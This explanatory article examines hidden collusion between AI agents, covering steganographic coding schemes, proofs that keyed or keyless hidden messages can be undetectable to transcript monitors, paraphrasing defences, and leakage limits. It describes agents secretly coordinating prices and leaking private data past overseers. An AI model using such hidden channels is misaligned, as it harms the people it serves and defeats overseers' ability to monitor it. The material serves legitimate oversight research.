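# Is hidden collusion between AI agents harder to detect than to prevent?

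## Two agents, an overseer and four meanings of "harder"

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or a firm, such as trading, booking travel and negotiating terms. They increasingly do this by writing messages to other agents. The overseer is the person or program responsible for that communication. In hidden collusion, two agents hide information in messages that look ordinary to the overseer, and use it to coordinate at the expense of the people they work for or deal with. The overseer can try to detect collusion by examining the messages and deciding whether they hide anything. It can also try to prevent collusion by changing or restricting the messages so that hidden content does not survive, which does not require deciding whether there was any.

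Suppose two firms sell the same goods on an online market, each through its own agent. Once an hour, an agent may post a remark about trading that the other sellers and the market's operator can read. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) simulates such a market with three sellers and three buyers. Each lot is worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off, and the only conflict is over how to split the 20. In one version, two sellers have a private instruction under which the first letter of one seller's remark tells the other whether to keep or lower its price, while everyone else sees small talk about the market.

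### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of this situation is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other, but the warden's men carry the letters and the warden reads every one. He permits the correspondence because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners accept these conditions because they have an escape to plan, and they must get the plan into letters that the warden will find harmless. They need steganography, which hides the existence of a message. Encryption alone hides only the content, and the warden would stop the correspondence if he saw a page of cipher.

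The story was something of a ruse. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, explain that Simmons wanted academics to look at a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to worry about what the other's equipment might smuggle out inside the permitted readings. Such a smuggling route is a covert channel: a path that carries information its overseers did not intend it to carry. (Computer scientists also know the task of closing such paths as the confinement problem.)

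A passive overseer only reads the messages, while an active overseer may also change them. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and got back the question "is father dead or deceased?" The censor was trying to disrupt a possible code without knowing whether there was one, and the reply strongly suggested there was. Usually an active overseer gets no such evidence. In the Second World War, according to Hopper, Langford and von Ahn in *Provably Secure Steganography*, many censors deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. This was a way to prevent hidden messages without detecting them, but it also damaged honest people's letters.

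### What counts as secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gives the definition that most later work starts from. Agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules and so compromise the system's purpose. The collusion is secret when they coordinate through hidden channels that look like innocuous communication. This definition can be divided into a motive, a means of coordinating, and a harmful joint act.

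To explain the motive, Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective $J$ into a primary goal $g$, such as the value of a portfolio, and a term $h$ for the conditions on reaching it, such as not committing fraud, so that $J = g + h$. Collusion raises $g$ whether or not it is secret. Getting caught lowers $h$, which secret collusion avoids. Suppose honest behaviour earns 10, collusion earns 12, and the penalty for discovery is 5. Then honesty scores 10, open collusion 7 and secret collusion 12. Motwani and colleagues rank secret collusion first, honesty second and open collusion last in general, though open collusion comes last only if the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 1, it would score 11 and beat honesty. Secret collusion comes first either way. The researchers point out that none of this requires intent to deceive, because optimising for a badly specified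 objective is enough.

The overseer can change either of two terms in these sums. Reliable detection restores the penalty, which lowers the value of secret collusion from 12 to 7. Prevention stops the agents from coordinating, so they never gain the extra 2.

The means is a shared method for writing and reading hidden messages. The agents may have it from the start, as the two sellers did, or they may each arrive at the same one without any contact, as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. When Motwani and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to pick a simple coding scheme that a copy of itself would also pick, the two choices matched about 56% of the time. For complex schemes, they matched about 16% of the time.

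The harmful act is the part people care about, and it can occur separately from the other two. Sellers whose agents earn a joint bonus may keep prices high with no hidden messages. Denamganaï includes such a case, collusion through shared incentives, and notes that a detector of codes would find nothing there. Agents can also have the means to collude and do no harm. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that debate in public for four rounds and then vote between two options, while a hidden subset may be working for one of them. Its comparison groups include agents that use a private channel honestly and agents that are told to collude and refuse. An overseer that flags these agents has found a private channel or a bad instruction, but no collusion. Error rates also depend on whether a failed attempt counts, so the error rate of a detector scored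 only on successful collusion cannot be compared with that of one scored on every attempt.

### Bits, distances and keys

Most results on hidden messages rest on a few ideas from probability and cryptography, and the sellers' hourly remarks are enough to illustrate them.

The *cover distribution* is the set of probabilities with which an honest agent would send each possible message. The *entropy* of that distribution, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how unpredictable the next message is. Suppose an honest seller's agent has four stock remarks. If it uses each a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits. If it favours some remarks, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. If it always posts the same remark, the entropy is zero. Entropy matters to the overseer because an agent can hide a message only in its choice of what to send or when, so an agent with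 no choice about either can't hide one.

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Formally, it is the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains once the second is known. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure leaks from a personal assistant that can read someone's health records and delegates routine work to an agent in the cloud. Suppose there is an even chance that a record contains a particular diagnosis, and the assistant closes its message with "thanks" or "regards". If the closing is unrelated to the diagnosis, the mutual information is 0 bits. If "thanks" always means the diagnosis is present and "regards" always means it is absent, the mutual information is 1 bit, the whole secret. If the closing matches the diagnosis three times in four, it is about 0.19 bits. In all three cases,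 an overseer at the boundary may see the two closings equally often.

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum, over all possible messages, of the absolute difference between each message's two probabilities. If an honest agent posts "busy" and "quiet" half the time each, and a colluding one posts them 70% and 30% of the time, the distance is 0.2. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no message in common.

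A *shared key* is a string of random bits that both agents know and the overseer does not. Suppose the assistant and the cloud agent both know the result of a fair coin flip, and the assistant reveals only whether the diagnosis "matches" it. The cloud agent learns the diagnosis, which is one bit of information, but the overseer and anyone else who doesn't know the result learn nothing, because "match" and "no match" are equally likely whatever the record contains.

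A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two long prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are long enough, no known program for ordinary computers can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

"Undetectable" can mean two things. A hidden message is *information-theoretically undetectable* if the colluding agent's messages have exactly the cover distribution. The total variation distance is then zero, and no amount of computing power helps the overseer. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, calls such a system perfectly secure, because an overseer who reads the message does no better than one who guesses without reading it. The weaker kind is *computational*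 undetectability, where the distributions differ but no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. For example, two agents might share only 256 random bits and use a program to stretch them into a million random-looking ones. An overseer with unlimited time could try all $2^{256}$ possible keys and see whether any explains the traffic, but no real overseer has enough time to do this. Hopper and colleagues show that hidden messages of this second kind exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

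Both definitions depend on the cover distribution, and Cachin acknowledges this weakness. If honest messages were strings of random bits, a perfectly encrypted message would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Cachin considers the crucial issue to be how well the model fits real traffic. For AI agents, that depends on knowing what an honest agent would have written, which an overseer seldom knows exactly.

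### Detection is a test, prevention is a bound

A detector has to decide whether the agents it observes are honest or colluding. It can wrongly accuse honest agents (a *false alarm*) or let colluding ones through (a *miss*). In practice, it computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. For any test, the two rates add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the honest and colluding distributions. With a distance of 0.2, as for "busy" and "quiet", the rates on a single message add up to at least 80%.

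It is easy for a monitor to avoid false alarms or to catch collusion if it doesn't have to do both. Denamganaï tested language-model monitors on 50 simulated markets, 10 of which had no collusion of any kind. A monitor that read only one seller's messages never flagged collusion, so it raised no false alarms but missed every case. Another, which read all the sellers' messages, flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion.

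Even a low false-alarm rate is also a problem, because most traffic is presumably honest. If 100 of 10,000 exchanges involve collusion, a detector that misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will catch 90 collusive exchanges and flag 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be wrong. Someone then has to investigate every alarm or cut off many agents that did nothing wrong.

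Prevention is measured by the *capacity* of the channel that remains after the overseer has changed or restricted the messages, which is the most bits a sender can still pass reliably in each one. Error rates are the wrong measure because prevention involves no accusations. A good result sets a limit on capacity that holds for every possible sender, including one that shares a key with the receiver. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, agents route incident reports and the overseer reduces each message to a fixed form. On their test data, no sender could then convey more than 0.028 bits per message about a private yes-or-no fact, and the receiver's decisions did not change.

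Whether a small bound on capacity is small enough depends on the harm it still allows. "Keep your price up" is a one-bit message. At a capacity of a hundredth of a bit per message, two agents need roughly a hundred messages to pass it. That is a real obstacle if they exchange only ten messages, but hardly one if they exchange thousands a day.

### Harder in what sense?

"Harder" can mean at least four things when we ask whether collusion is harder to detect than to prevent, and a method can be easy in one sense but prohibitively hard in another.

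One meaning of "harder" is that a task takes more computation. The overseer that would have to try $2^{256}$ keys has all the evidence it needs, but the search takes more computation than it can do. Rewriting a message takes one more call to a language model, and reducing it to a fixed form may take less.

Detection also gets easier with more messages, but only if the two distributions differ. The colluding agent described earlier posts "busy" 70% of the time, while an honest one does so 50% of the time. If the overseer judges by one message and raises the alarm when it is "busy", it accuses half of all honest agents and misses 30% of colluding ones. If it waits for 100 independent messages and raises the alarm when 59 or more are "busy", it accuses about 4% of honest agents and misses fewer than 1% of colluding ones. Cachin shows that, in general, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the best achievable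 miss rate falls exponentially with the number of independent messages, and falls more slowly the closer the distributions are. Pandey and colleagues measured the effect on a small language model that leaked one private bit per message. They scored each monitor by the chance that it ranks a random leaking sample above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A monitor that knew how the sender chose its messages scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. Monitors without that knowledge stayed near 0.5 on single messages. Waiting for more messages helps an overseer that knows what to look for, but the harm may well be done before it has seen enough of them.

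Detection and prevention also require different kinds of access. Motwani and colleagues distinguish overseers that can only read the channels from those that can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate the agent. They similarly separate active overseers that can only insert messages from those that can modify the agents themselves. The test that Denamganaï proposes needs a log of every prompt and the ability to run a fresh copy of the receiving agent on edited prompts. That access may be routine inside one company, but it is a lot to ask of two competing firms. In the health-record case, the missing evidence is the private record itself, which the overseer could not inspect without causing another disclosure. Prevention requires less knowledge of the agents but more control over their communication, since someone must be able to intercept their messages and have the authority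 to change them.

Finally, preventing collusion can make agents less useful. Rewriting can garble a message or slow it down, and a fixed format excludes anything its designer didn't foresee. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that free-form communication is essential if agents are to handle new kinds of task, but also makes secret collusion possible. Detection can reduce usefulness too. Motwani and colleagues note that it adds computation and delay, and that a high false-alarm rate can disrupt the network it is meant to protect.

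The question would be trivial if the loss of useful communication didn't count. An overseer can always cut the line between the agents, which takes no computation, no evidence and no access to the agents. Less bluntly, as Hopper and colleagues observe, an active warden with unlimited powers could remove anything hidden in the messages by replacing each one with a fresh draw from the cover distribution. The sellers' remarks would still read like remarks about the market, but they would be worthless because none of them would be about what the seller had actually seen. Hopper and colleagues therefore limit what the warden may do to a message, for instance to altering at most 1% of its bits. Whether hidden content can get past the warden is an interesting problem only under such a limit.

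Detection also has a trivial solution, which is to accuse everyone. This catches all collusion, but it stops as much honest communication as cutting the line does. A fair comparison requires fixing how much honest communication must get through, then determining how much computation, how many messages and how much access each approach needs to keep hidden communication below a harmful level.

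## Why hidden messages can be undetectable in a transcript

An overseer that only reads messages can detect collusion only if colluding agents write differently from how honest agents would have written in their place. Cryptographers have proved that agents can reduce this difference to zero, or to something too small for any efficient program to find. To reduce it to zero, the agents must share beforehand a long string of random bits that the overseer has never seen. To evade every overseer with realistic computing power, a short shared key is enough, and a 2026 result shows that agents can do this without a shared key.

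### When the two distributions are identical

Cachin's definition, which dates from 1998, measures the difference by relative entropy. If honest agents send message $m$ with probability $C(m)$ and colluding agents send it with probability $S(m)$, the relative entropy is

$$D(C\,\|\,S)=\sum_m C(m)\,\log_2\frac{C(m)}{S(m)}.$$

A hiding method is $\epsilon$-secure if this number is below $\epsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Total variation distance measures how well an overseer can do with a single observation, while relative entropy measures how quickly detection improves with more messages. For the agent that posts "busy" 70% of the time instead of 50%, the relative entropy is about 0.126 bits per message. In the long run, at a fixed false-alarm rate, the best achievable miss rate halves about every eight messages. If the relative entropy is zero, the miss rate never falls, however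 many messages the overseer sees.

The two distributions must match over whole conversations, not just message by message. Hopper and colleagues illustrate this with the numbered packets that computers send each other. Every odd number is an ordinary packet number, but a computer that sent only odd-numbered packets would soon attract attention. Their cover distribution therefore makes each message's probability depend on everything the agent has sent before. An overseer that keeps all the traffic can catch patterns it would miss if it checked each message and then discarded it.

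For years, the known methods with perfect security worked only for special kinds of traffic. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), for example, covers sources with finite memory, in which each message depends on at most a fixed number of earlier ones. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues removed this restriction in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022). They proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling.

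A coupling is a way of pairing two random quantities without changing the probabilities for either one. For example, two fair coins can be tossed separately or glued together so that they always land the same way up. Both arrangements are couplings because each coin still comes up heads half the time. Someone who sees only one coin's results therefore can't tell whether the coins are glued together.

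In the theorem, one quantity is the visible message $m$. The other is the hidden content after encryption, $x$, which looks like a string of fair coin flips to anyone without the key. The overseer doesn't know $x$, so the probabilities it faces are averages over all the values $x$ might have:

$$S(m)=\sum_x P(x)\,P(m\mid x).$$

If $x$ and $m$ form a coupling, this average equals $C(m)$ by definition, so the relative entropy is zero. Conversely, if a method is perfectly secure, the average equals $C(m)$ for every message, so $x$ and $m$ form a coupling. The message can depend heavily on $x$ without changing the average.

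Perfect hiding can be fast enough to matter. The amount of hidden information can't exceed the entropy of honest messages, but perfect security doesn't require it to be much lower. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their perfectly secure method on text from GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), synthetic speech and generated images. The measured divergence from honest output was about the size of the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods diverged by many orders of magnitude more. Their method also generally carried more hidden bits per step than the less secure ones.

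For perfect security, the encrypted content must look uniformly random whatever the message. This requires a key with about one random bit for each hidden bit, and the agents can't reuse any of the key. Even a key that lasts for years is easy to store. If two sellers' agents pass one hidden bit an hour, a one-megabyte file of random bits would last them more than nine hundred years.

### A short key and an overseer with limited time

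Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002 that a short key is enough if one-way functions exist and the overseer can run only efficient programs. They define security as a game with rules that strongly favour the overseer. It knows the cover distribution, the hiding method and the history of the conversation. It may even dictate what the hidden content will be. It then sends requests to a source that returns either honest messages or messages with that content inside, and guesses which kind it has received. The overseer's advantage is

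$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{hidden content}]-\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{honest}]\bigr|,$$

and a method is secure if this number is negligible for every efficient overseer.

The proof covers all possible detectors at once, using a technique cryptographers call reduction. The agents stretch their short key with a pseudorandom function, an efficient program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Suppose a detector flags 60% of collusive transcripts and 50% of honest ones. Hopper and colleagues show that if the hiding method used truly random bits instead of pseudorandom ones, the messages would have exactly the cover distribution, so the detector would have to flag 50% of them, the same as for honest traffic. The gap of ten percentage points can therefore come only from the difference between pseudorandom and random bits.

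But such a detector could also distinguish truly random bits from pseudorandom ones. Someone could run the hiding method with bits from an unknown source, feed the resulting messages to the detector and count how often it raises an alarm. This test would have the same ten-point advantage as the detector and take only a little more time. By assumption no such test exists, so the detector can't exist either.

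This conclusion applies even to monitors that nobody has built yet. If two agents stretch their key with AES, the cipher behind much of the world's encrypted traffic, then an efficient detector for their messages would amount to an attack on AES. Using a more perceptive language model as the overseer would not help unless it could break the cipher. The theorem does not rule out catching agents that hide messages badly, such as the two sellers in Denamganaï's market, whose first-letter code would fail the game at once.

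### Watermarks that only a key reveals

Hidden signals that outsiders can't find also have legitimate uses. A company may want to recognise its language model's writing later, for example in a student's homework, without making the text worse. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a watermark can do this if one-way functions exist. No efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original without the secret key, even if it can send both models as many prompts as it likes and base each one on earlier answers. The company can use the key to recognise nearly every response that has enough entropy, and it will almost never flag text that someone wrote independently of the key.

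Undetectable watermarks use the same mathematics as the prisoners' hidden messages. Christ and colleagues note that applying the security game of Hopper and colleagues to watermarks gives their own notion of undetectability. The watermark is, in effect, a hidden message whose content is always "this came from our model". *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extends the result to messages with any content.

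An overseer can't detect hidden messages of this sort by checking the quality of the prose or of the agent's work. Any efficient measure of quality is also an efficient test for the watermark. If a judge model's scores or the success rates on a task differed for marked text, the difference would reveal the watermark, which the theorem rules out. Some watermarks have weaker guarantees. Christ and colleagues describe one scheme in which any single response looks exactly like unmarked text, but the responses correlate with each other in ways that become noticeable when someone collects several.

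An overseer also can't treat every hidden signal as evidence of collusion. The provider of an agent's model may have put a watermark there with the best intentions, and without the key a watermark and a conspiracy look equally like nothing at all. With the key, by contrast, detection is a short calculation with almost no false alarms. The same text is easy to check for one reader and hopeless for another, and all that separates them is a few hundred bits of knowledge. (Removing a watermark takes no key: Christ and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, a user willing to pay for it can strip any undetectable watermark.)

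### Agents that share no secret

The overseer can prevent perfectly secure hiding by making sure that agents from different firms never share a key. *Public-Key Steganography* points out that in the information-theoretic models, secure hiding is impossible between two parties with no shared secret. Without one, an overseer with unlimited computing power can work out anything the receiver can.

Real overseers, however, have limited computing power. In *Undetectable Conversations between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) prove under cryptographic hardness assumptions that two agents can hold a hidden conversation that no efficient passive auditor can tell from an honest exchange. The result holds even if the agents have not agreed on a key in advance, provided that enough of their messages contain at least a constant amount of randomness.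 They conclude that auditing transcripts alone cannot rule out covert coordination between AI agents.

### Is there enough entropy?

All these theorems assume that honest messages are unpredictable enough. Hopper and colleagues measure this unpredictability by *minimum entropy*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the most likely message. For the four stock remarks with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the minimum entropy is 1 bit, although the ordinary entropy is 1.75 bits. Hopper and colleagues require, roughly, that every so often the agent sends a message that has some probable alternative.

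Christ and colleagues use the stricter measure because average entropy can be misleading. In their extreme example, a model answers every prompt with "done" 99% of the time and with a string of 1,000 random bits the rest of the time. Its average entropy is more than 10 bits per response, but 99% of its responses can't carry a watermark. If the key-holder's test flagged "done", it would also flag everyone else who wrote it, and anyone could notice if the watermarked model avoided the word.

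Christ and colleagues therefore look at each response separately. A response with probability $p$ has an *empirical entropy* of $-\log_2 p$, so an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about 10 bits. There can be at most $2^t$ responses with $t$ bits or fewer. An overseer with access to the original model can estimate how often each of them should occur, then count how often it does. For 10 bits, the overseer must track at most 1,024 responses, which is easy. For 100 bits, no computer could do it. Christ and colleagues prove that this counting will expose any method that regularly marks responses with at most $t$ bits, though the time it takes grows exponentially with $t$.

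The entropy assumption holds for most free-form writing, but not for a single confirmation that an order has arrived. Christ and colleagues report that the empirical entropy of natural language grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, which they also checked on the output of popular language models. The entropy that their watermark needs grows only with the square root of the length. A text four times as long has about four times the entropy but needs only twice as much, so a long enough text will always have enough. Short messages help the overseer only if the agents also send few of them, because entropy adds up across messages.

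### Who knows what honest messages look like?

In Cachin's model, the sender, the receiver and the overseer all know the exact cover distribution. They seldom do in reality, and for a long time this was the best reason to doubt that the theorems had much practical relevance.

Agents can hide messages without fully knowing the distribution of honest messages. In the construction of Hopper and colleagues, the sender only has to be able to sample honest messages, as anyone who can write them presumably can. They prove that some such ability is necessary, because any agent with a secure hiding method could efficiently generate realistic honest messages by hiding random content. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* gives a method for finite-memory sources that requires only a known limit on the source's memory, but also shows that hiding runs into computational limits if nothing is assumed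 about the source.

Hopper and colleagues call the source of samples the weakest point of their constructions. Their proofs require a source that can return to an earlier point in the conversation and draw a new, independent sample. A human letter-writer can't do this, because the second attempt at a letter will show traces of the first, and Hopper and colleagues expect a real warden to exploit this. But a language model can start again from the same prompt as often as necessary without remembering its previous attempts. It also gives the probability of every possible next word, which is more than the proofs require. This weakness is therefore much less serious for AI agents than for human prisoners.

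Small errors can still add up to a detectable difference. Suppose two colluding agents imitate honest messages slightly wrongly, so that each message adds 0.001 bits of relative entropy, too little to notice in one message. Over 10,000 independent messages, an overseer that knew the distributions of both honest and colluding messages could catch roughly 98% of colluding agents while accusing 5% of honest ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found divergences as small as rounding errors, but they were comparing GPT-2's output with GPT-2's own distribution. An overseer that expected letters from a person could have spotted the difference, with or without hidden content. That difference would give human spies away, but not AI agents, whose honest messages also come from a model.

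Not knowing the cover distribution mostly hurts the overseer. An agent knows its own prompt and can compute what it would honestly have said. The overseer may have to guess the prompt, the private data and perhaps the model version, and if its estimate of honest traffic is off by the same 0.001 bits, it may falsely accuse many agents. The theorems assume the overseer knows the cover distribution, and it still can't detect anything.

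### An overseer that only reads

The theorems so far concern whether an overseer can notice a hidden message. They assume a passive overseer, and that assumption matters a lot for whether the message arrives. *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark* puts language-model agents in a version of the prisoners' problem and gives them perfectly secure steganography, which makes detection from the messages pointless. The countermeasure it considers is paraphrasing.

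Editing the messages may also fail to stop hidden communication if the overseer has to preserve their meaning. Hopper and colleagues represent the edits it can make as a list of permitted substitutions. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of honest messages, weighted by probability, that the overseer could turn into a single message using these substitutions. If $\delta = 1$, the overseer can send that message every time, and the receiver learns nothing. If $\delta$ is smaller, the agents can still get hidden content through, provided that they know the permitted substitutions and can generate honest messages in a repeatable way. However, no method designed to work for every cover distribution can reliably carry more than $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits per message. This limit is 1 bit if the overseer can merge half of the honest messages into one, and about 0.15 bits if it can merge 90% of them.

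The limit on how much hidden information gets through doesn't depend on how well the agents hide it. Agents with perfect security, a long key and an exact model of honest traffic are as vulnerable to edits as agents that hide their messages poorly. They are sometimes more vulnerable, because a crude code based on the meaning of the words may survive an edit that destroys a subtler one.

### What changes if P = NP

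The results for short keys and for agents without keys all depend on the overseer's limited computing power. To see how much, suppose that P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can efficiently check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The solution to a large sudoku, for example, is easy to check but seems hard to find. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

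Christ and colleagues show how an overseer with unlimited computing time could detect an otherwise undetectable watermark. Let the key have $K$ bits, and let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of the marked model's responses that the key-holder can recognise. The overseer collects $10K/\epsilon^2$ responses from the original model and as many from the suspect one. It then tries all $2^K$ possible keys, looking for one under which the suspect's responses pass the key-holder's test much more often than the original's. With a 256-bit key and half the responses recognisable, this takes about 20,000 responses in total, which a busy service might produce in minutes, but searching all $2^{256}$ keys is infeasible.

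If P = NP, the search is efficient too. Checking one key against the responses is quick, so whether any key fits is an NP question, which the overseer can answer efficiently. The overseer can also recover the key one bit at a time, by asking whether some fitting key begins with 0 and then settling the remaining bits of the 256-bit key in the same way. It needs enough traffic to be confident that a fit is not a coincidence. If honest traffic would fit any particular key with probability $2^{-300}$, the chance that it fits at least one of $2^{256}$ keys is at most $2^{-44}$, which is negligible.

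The same reasoning would, in theory, rule out one-way functions in general, and with them the short-key hiding of Hopper and colleagues and the keyless conversations of Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. In practice, an "efficient" algorithm whose running time grew with the hundredth power of the key length would be too slow to use. A proof that P and NP differ would not show that these methods are secure either, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy for the keys that people actually use.

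Now suppose the agents share a long, truly random key and use each bit only once. The overseer can still search for a key that fits the transcript, and if P = NP it can do so quickly. It will always find one, even for an honest transcript, because every transcript fits some key. A seller's remark about the market might mean "keep your price up" under one key and "lower it" under another, and the overseer has no reason to prefer either key, or to think that there is a key at all. Honest and colluding transcripts have identical distributions, so a faster program can't tell them apart. Christ and colleagues note that watermarks can have this property too, as long as the overseer sees only a limited number of responses, since a key of any fixed length eventually runs out.

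A hidden message's security depends on where the random bits in the shared key came from, not on how many there are. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) builds on a steganographic analogue of the one-time pad, the cipher that uses each key bit once. It extends this scheme to longer messages by stretching a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator. If P = NP, the basic scheme would remain secure but the extension would not. Likewise, a megabyte of shared key that a program generated from a 256-bit seed would give two agents no more protection than the seed itself.

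Hopper and colleagues also claim that hiding with a short key is possible *only if* one-way functions exist, but this needs a qualification. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, by Berndt and Lískiewicz, presents a system that relies on no unproven assumption, so it would remain secure even if P = NP. However, it lets the agents use more computation than an efficient program can, so it describes colluders with far more computing power than their overseer. *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* (2016), by the same two researchers, shows that when the agents must also be efficient, the answer depends on the cover distribution. For one kind of traffic, secure hiding is possible exactly if one-way functions exist. For another, secure hiding would imply that they do *not* exist, so it is impossible if they do.

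The common claim that detecting hidden messages is computationally harder than preventing them is fair when the agents share a short key, or none, and have roughly the overseer's computing power. The transcript then contains the evidence, but the overseer can't process it in time unless one-way functions fail. If the agents share a long random key, the claim is wrong because the transcript doesn't give the overseer enough information, which makes detection from it impossible whether or not P = NP.

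## What a record of messages can and cannot certify

A transcript can be useless as evidence if the agents share a key, or if the overseer doesn't know what the sending agent knew. In the health-record case, the overseer can keep every message the assistant sends to the cloud agent, and may know exactly how often an honest assistant would send each one. But it normally can't see which record each message was based on. Pandey and colleagues worked out what this overseer can conclude. Their main results don't assume that the agents share a key.

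### The missing pairing

Let $\mu(f)$ be the probability of each private fact $f$, and let $C$ again be the cover distribution. Suppose the overseer knows both exactly, and the suspect agent's messages match $C$ exactly. The leakage, measured as mutual information, then depends only on how often each fact occurs with each message, which the overseer still doesn't know.

Picture a table with a row for each fact and a column for each message. The overseer knows the row totals and the column totals but none of the entries. Every way of filling in the table is a coupling of $\mu$ and $C$, and describes a sender that the overseer can't rule out. Pandey and colleagues prove that the leakage of these senders takes every value from zero to

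$$G(\mu,C)=H(\mu)+H(C)-\min_{\gamma}H(\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ runs over all the couplings and $H(\gamma)$ is the entropy of the fact and the message taken together. The formula holds because mutual information also equals the two separate entropies minus the joint one. The totals fix the separate entropies, so the leakage is largest when the joint entropy is smallest.

Suppose a diagnosis is present half the time, and the assistant signs off with "thanks" in two thirds of its messages and "regards" in the rest. The sign-off could leak nothing about the diagnosis or as much as 0.459 bits, and an overseer that knows only these frequencies can't narrow that range. Watching the cloud agent doesn't help if its reaction to each message is fixed, because its actions then have the same distribution however much the messages leak. In general, the range shrinks to a single value only if the private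 fact was certain in advance or the sender always sends the same message.

An agent can leak information without doing its job worse, as an example from Pandey and colleagues shows. The agent sends each incident report it reads to one of 16 equally likely routes. Each report also contains a private bit, a fair coin flip unrelated to the route. The agent's message consists of the route and one extra binary digit. An honest agent chooses the extra digit at random, while a leaking agent sets it equal to the private bit.

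Both agents route every incident correctly, and both send a 1 as the extra digit half the time. Every combination of route, message and action is equally common under both. The honest agent's messages carry 4 bits about the report, which is just the choice among 16 routes. The leaking agent's messages carry 5. From the message frequencies alone, the leakage could be anything from 0 to 5 bits. Telling the overseer the true route of every incident narrows this to between 4 and 5, and the remaining uncertainty is exactly the bit that was supposed to stay private. In general, knowing how messages depend on the task settles the total leakage only if, for each task, either the other private facts or the message can take just one value. (A fixed message format aims at the latter.)

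An agent that matches only the frequencies in each round can still be detected over several rounds, as the sender of odd-numbered packets would be. For example, if it reports the same diagnosis in every message, an overseer that knows the code will notice within a few rounds. The range of possible leakage can also grow faster than the number of messages. In the example with the two closings, twice the single-round maximum is 0.918 bits, but two independent rounds allow up to 1.394 bits if the sender knows both facts before it writes anything, and up to 1.099 bits if it learns the second fact only after the first message.

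If a trusted source supplied the private bit with each message, the leak in the routing example would be easy to detect. An honest agent's extra digit would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the bit ten times in a row, while the leaking agent's would match every time.

### A hard calculation is a different problem

The upper end of the interval is NP-hard to compute in general, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem in NP. For a fair private bit, the maximum is a full bit exactly when the messages can be split into two groups that each have a total probability of one half. If the probabilities are 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, it is easy to see that 0.31 and 0.19 make one such group. With a few hundred messages, there are too many possible splits to check one by one. Deciding whether an equal split exists is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem.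 In *On the Entropy of Couplings*, Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013) proved that finding the minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard by a reduction from the related subset-sum problem.

Approximating the maximum is much easier. Efficient algorithms already came within about 0.53 bits of it before *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (Compton, 2025) showed that any fixed precision is possible in polynomial time. The degree of the polynomial is enormous, so the result only shows what is possible in principle. An error of half a bit hardly matters in an estimate of how much of a long medical record could have leaked, but it matters a great deal for a single diagnosis.

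None of this explains why the overseer can't tell the two routing agents apart, because the maximum there is 5 bits and takes no hard computation to find. An overseer given the exact maximum in every case would know how wide the interval is, but not where in it the agent's leakage falls. An overseer with a trusted record of which fact went with which message could calculate the leakage directly, without the maximum. The overseer can't tell the agents apart because it lacks access to the private facts, which a faster computer wouldn't provide.

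### Honest messages can give a leaking agent away

So far the leaking agent has matched the honest distribution exactly. Many leaking agents won't, and the overseer can then learn something from the messages alone. Pandey and colleagues analyse an agent that drafts several ordinary replies and lets the private bit influence which one it sends. An honest agent could have written any of them, but the bit's influence can change how often each appears.

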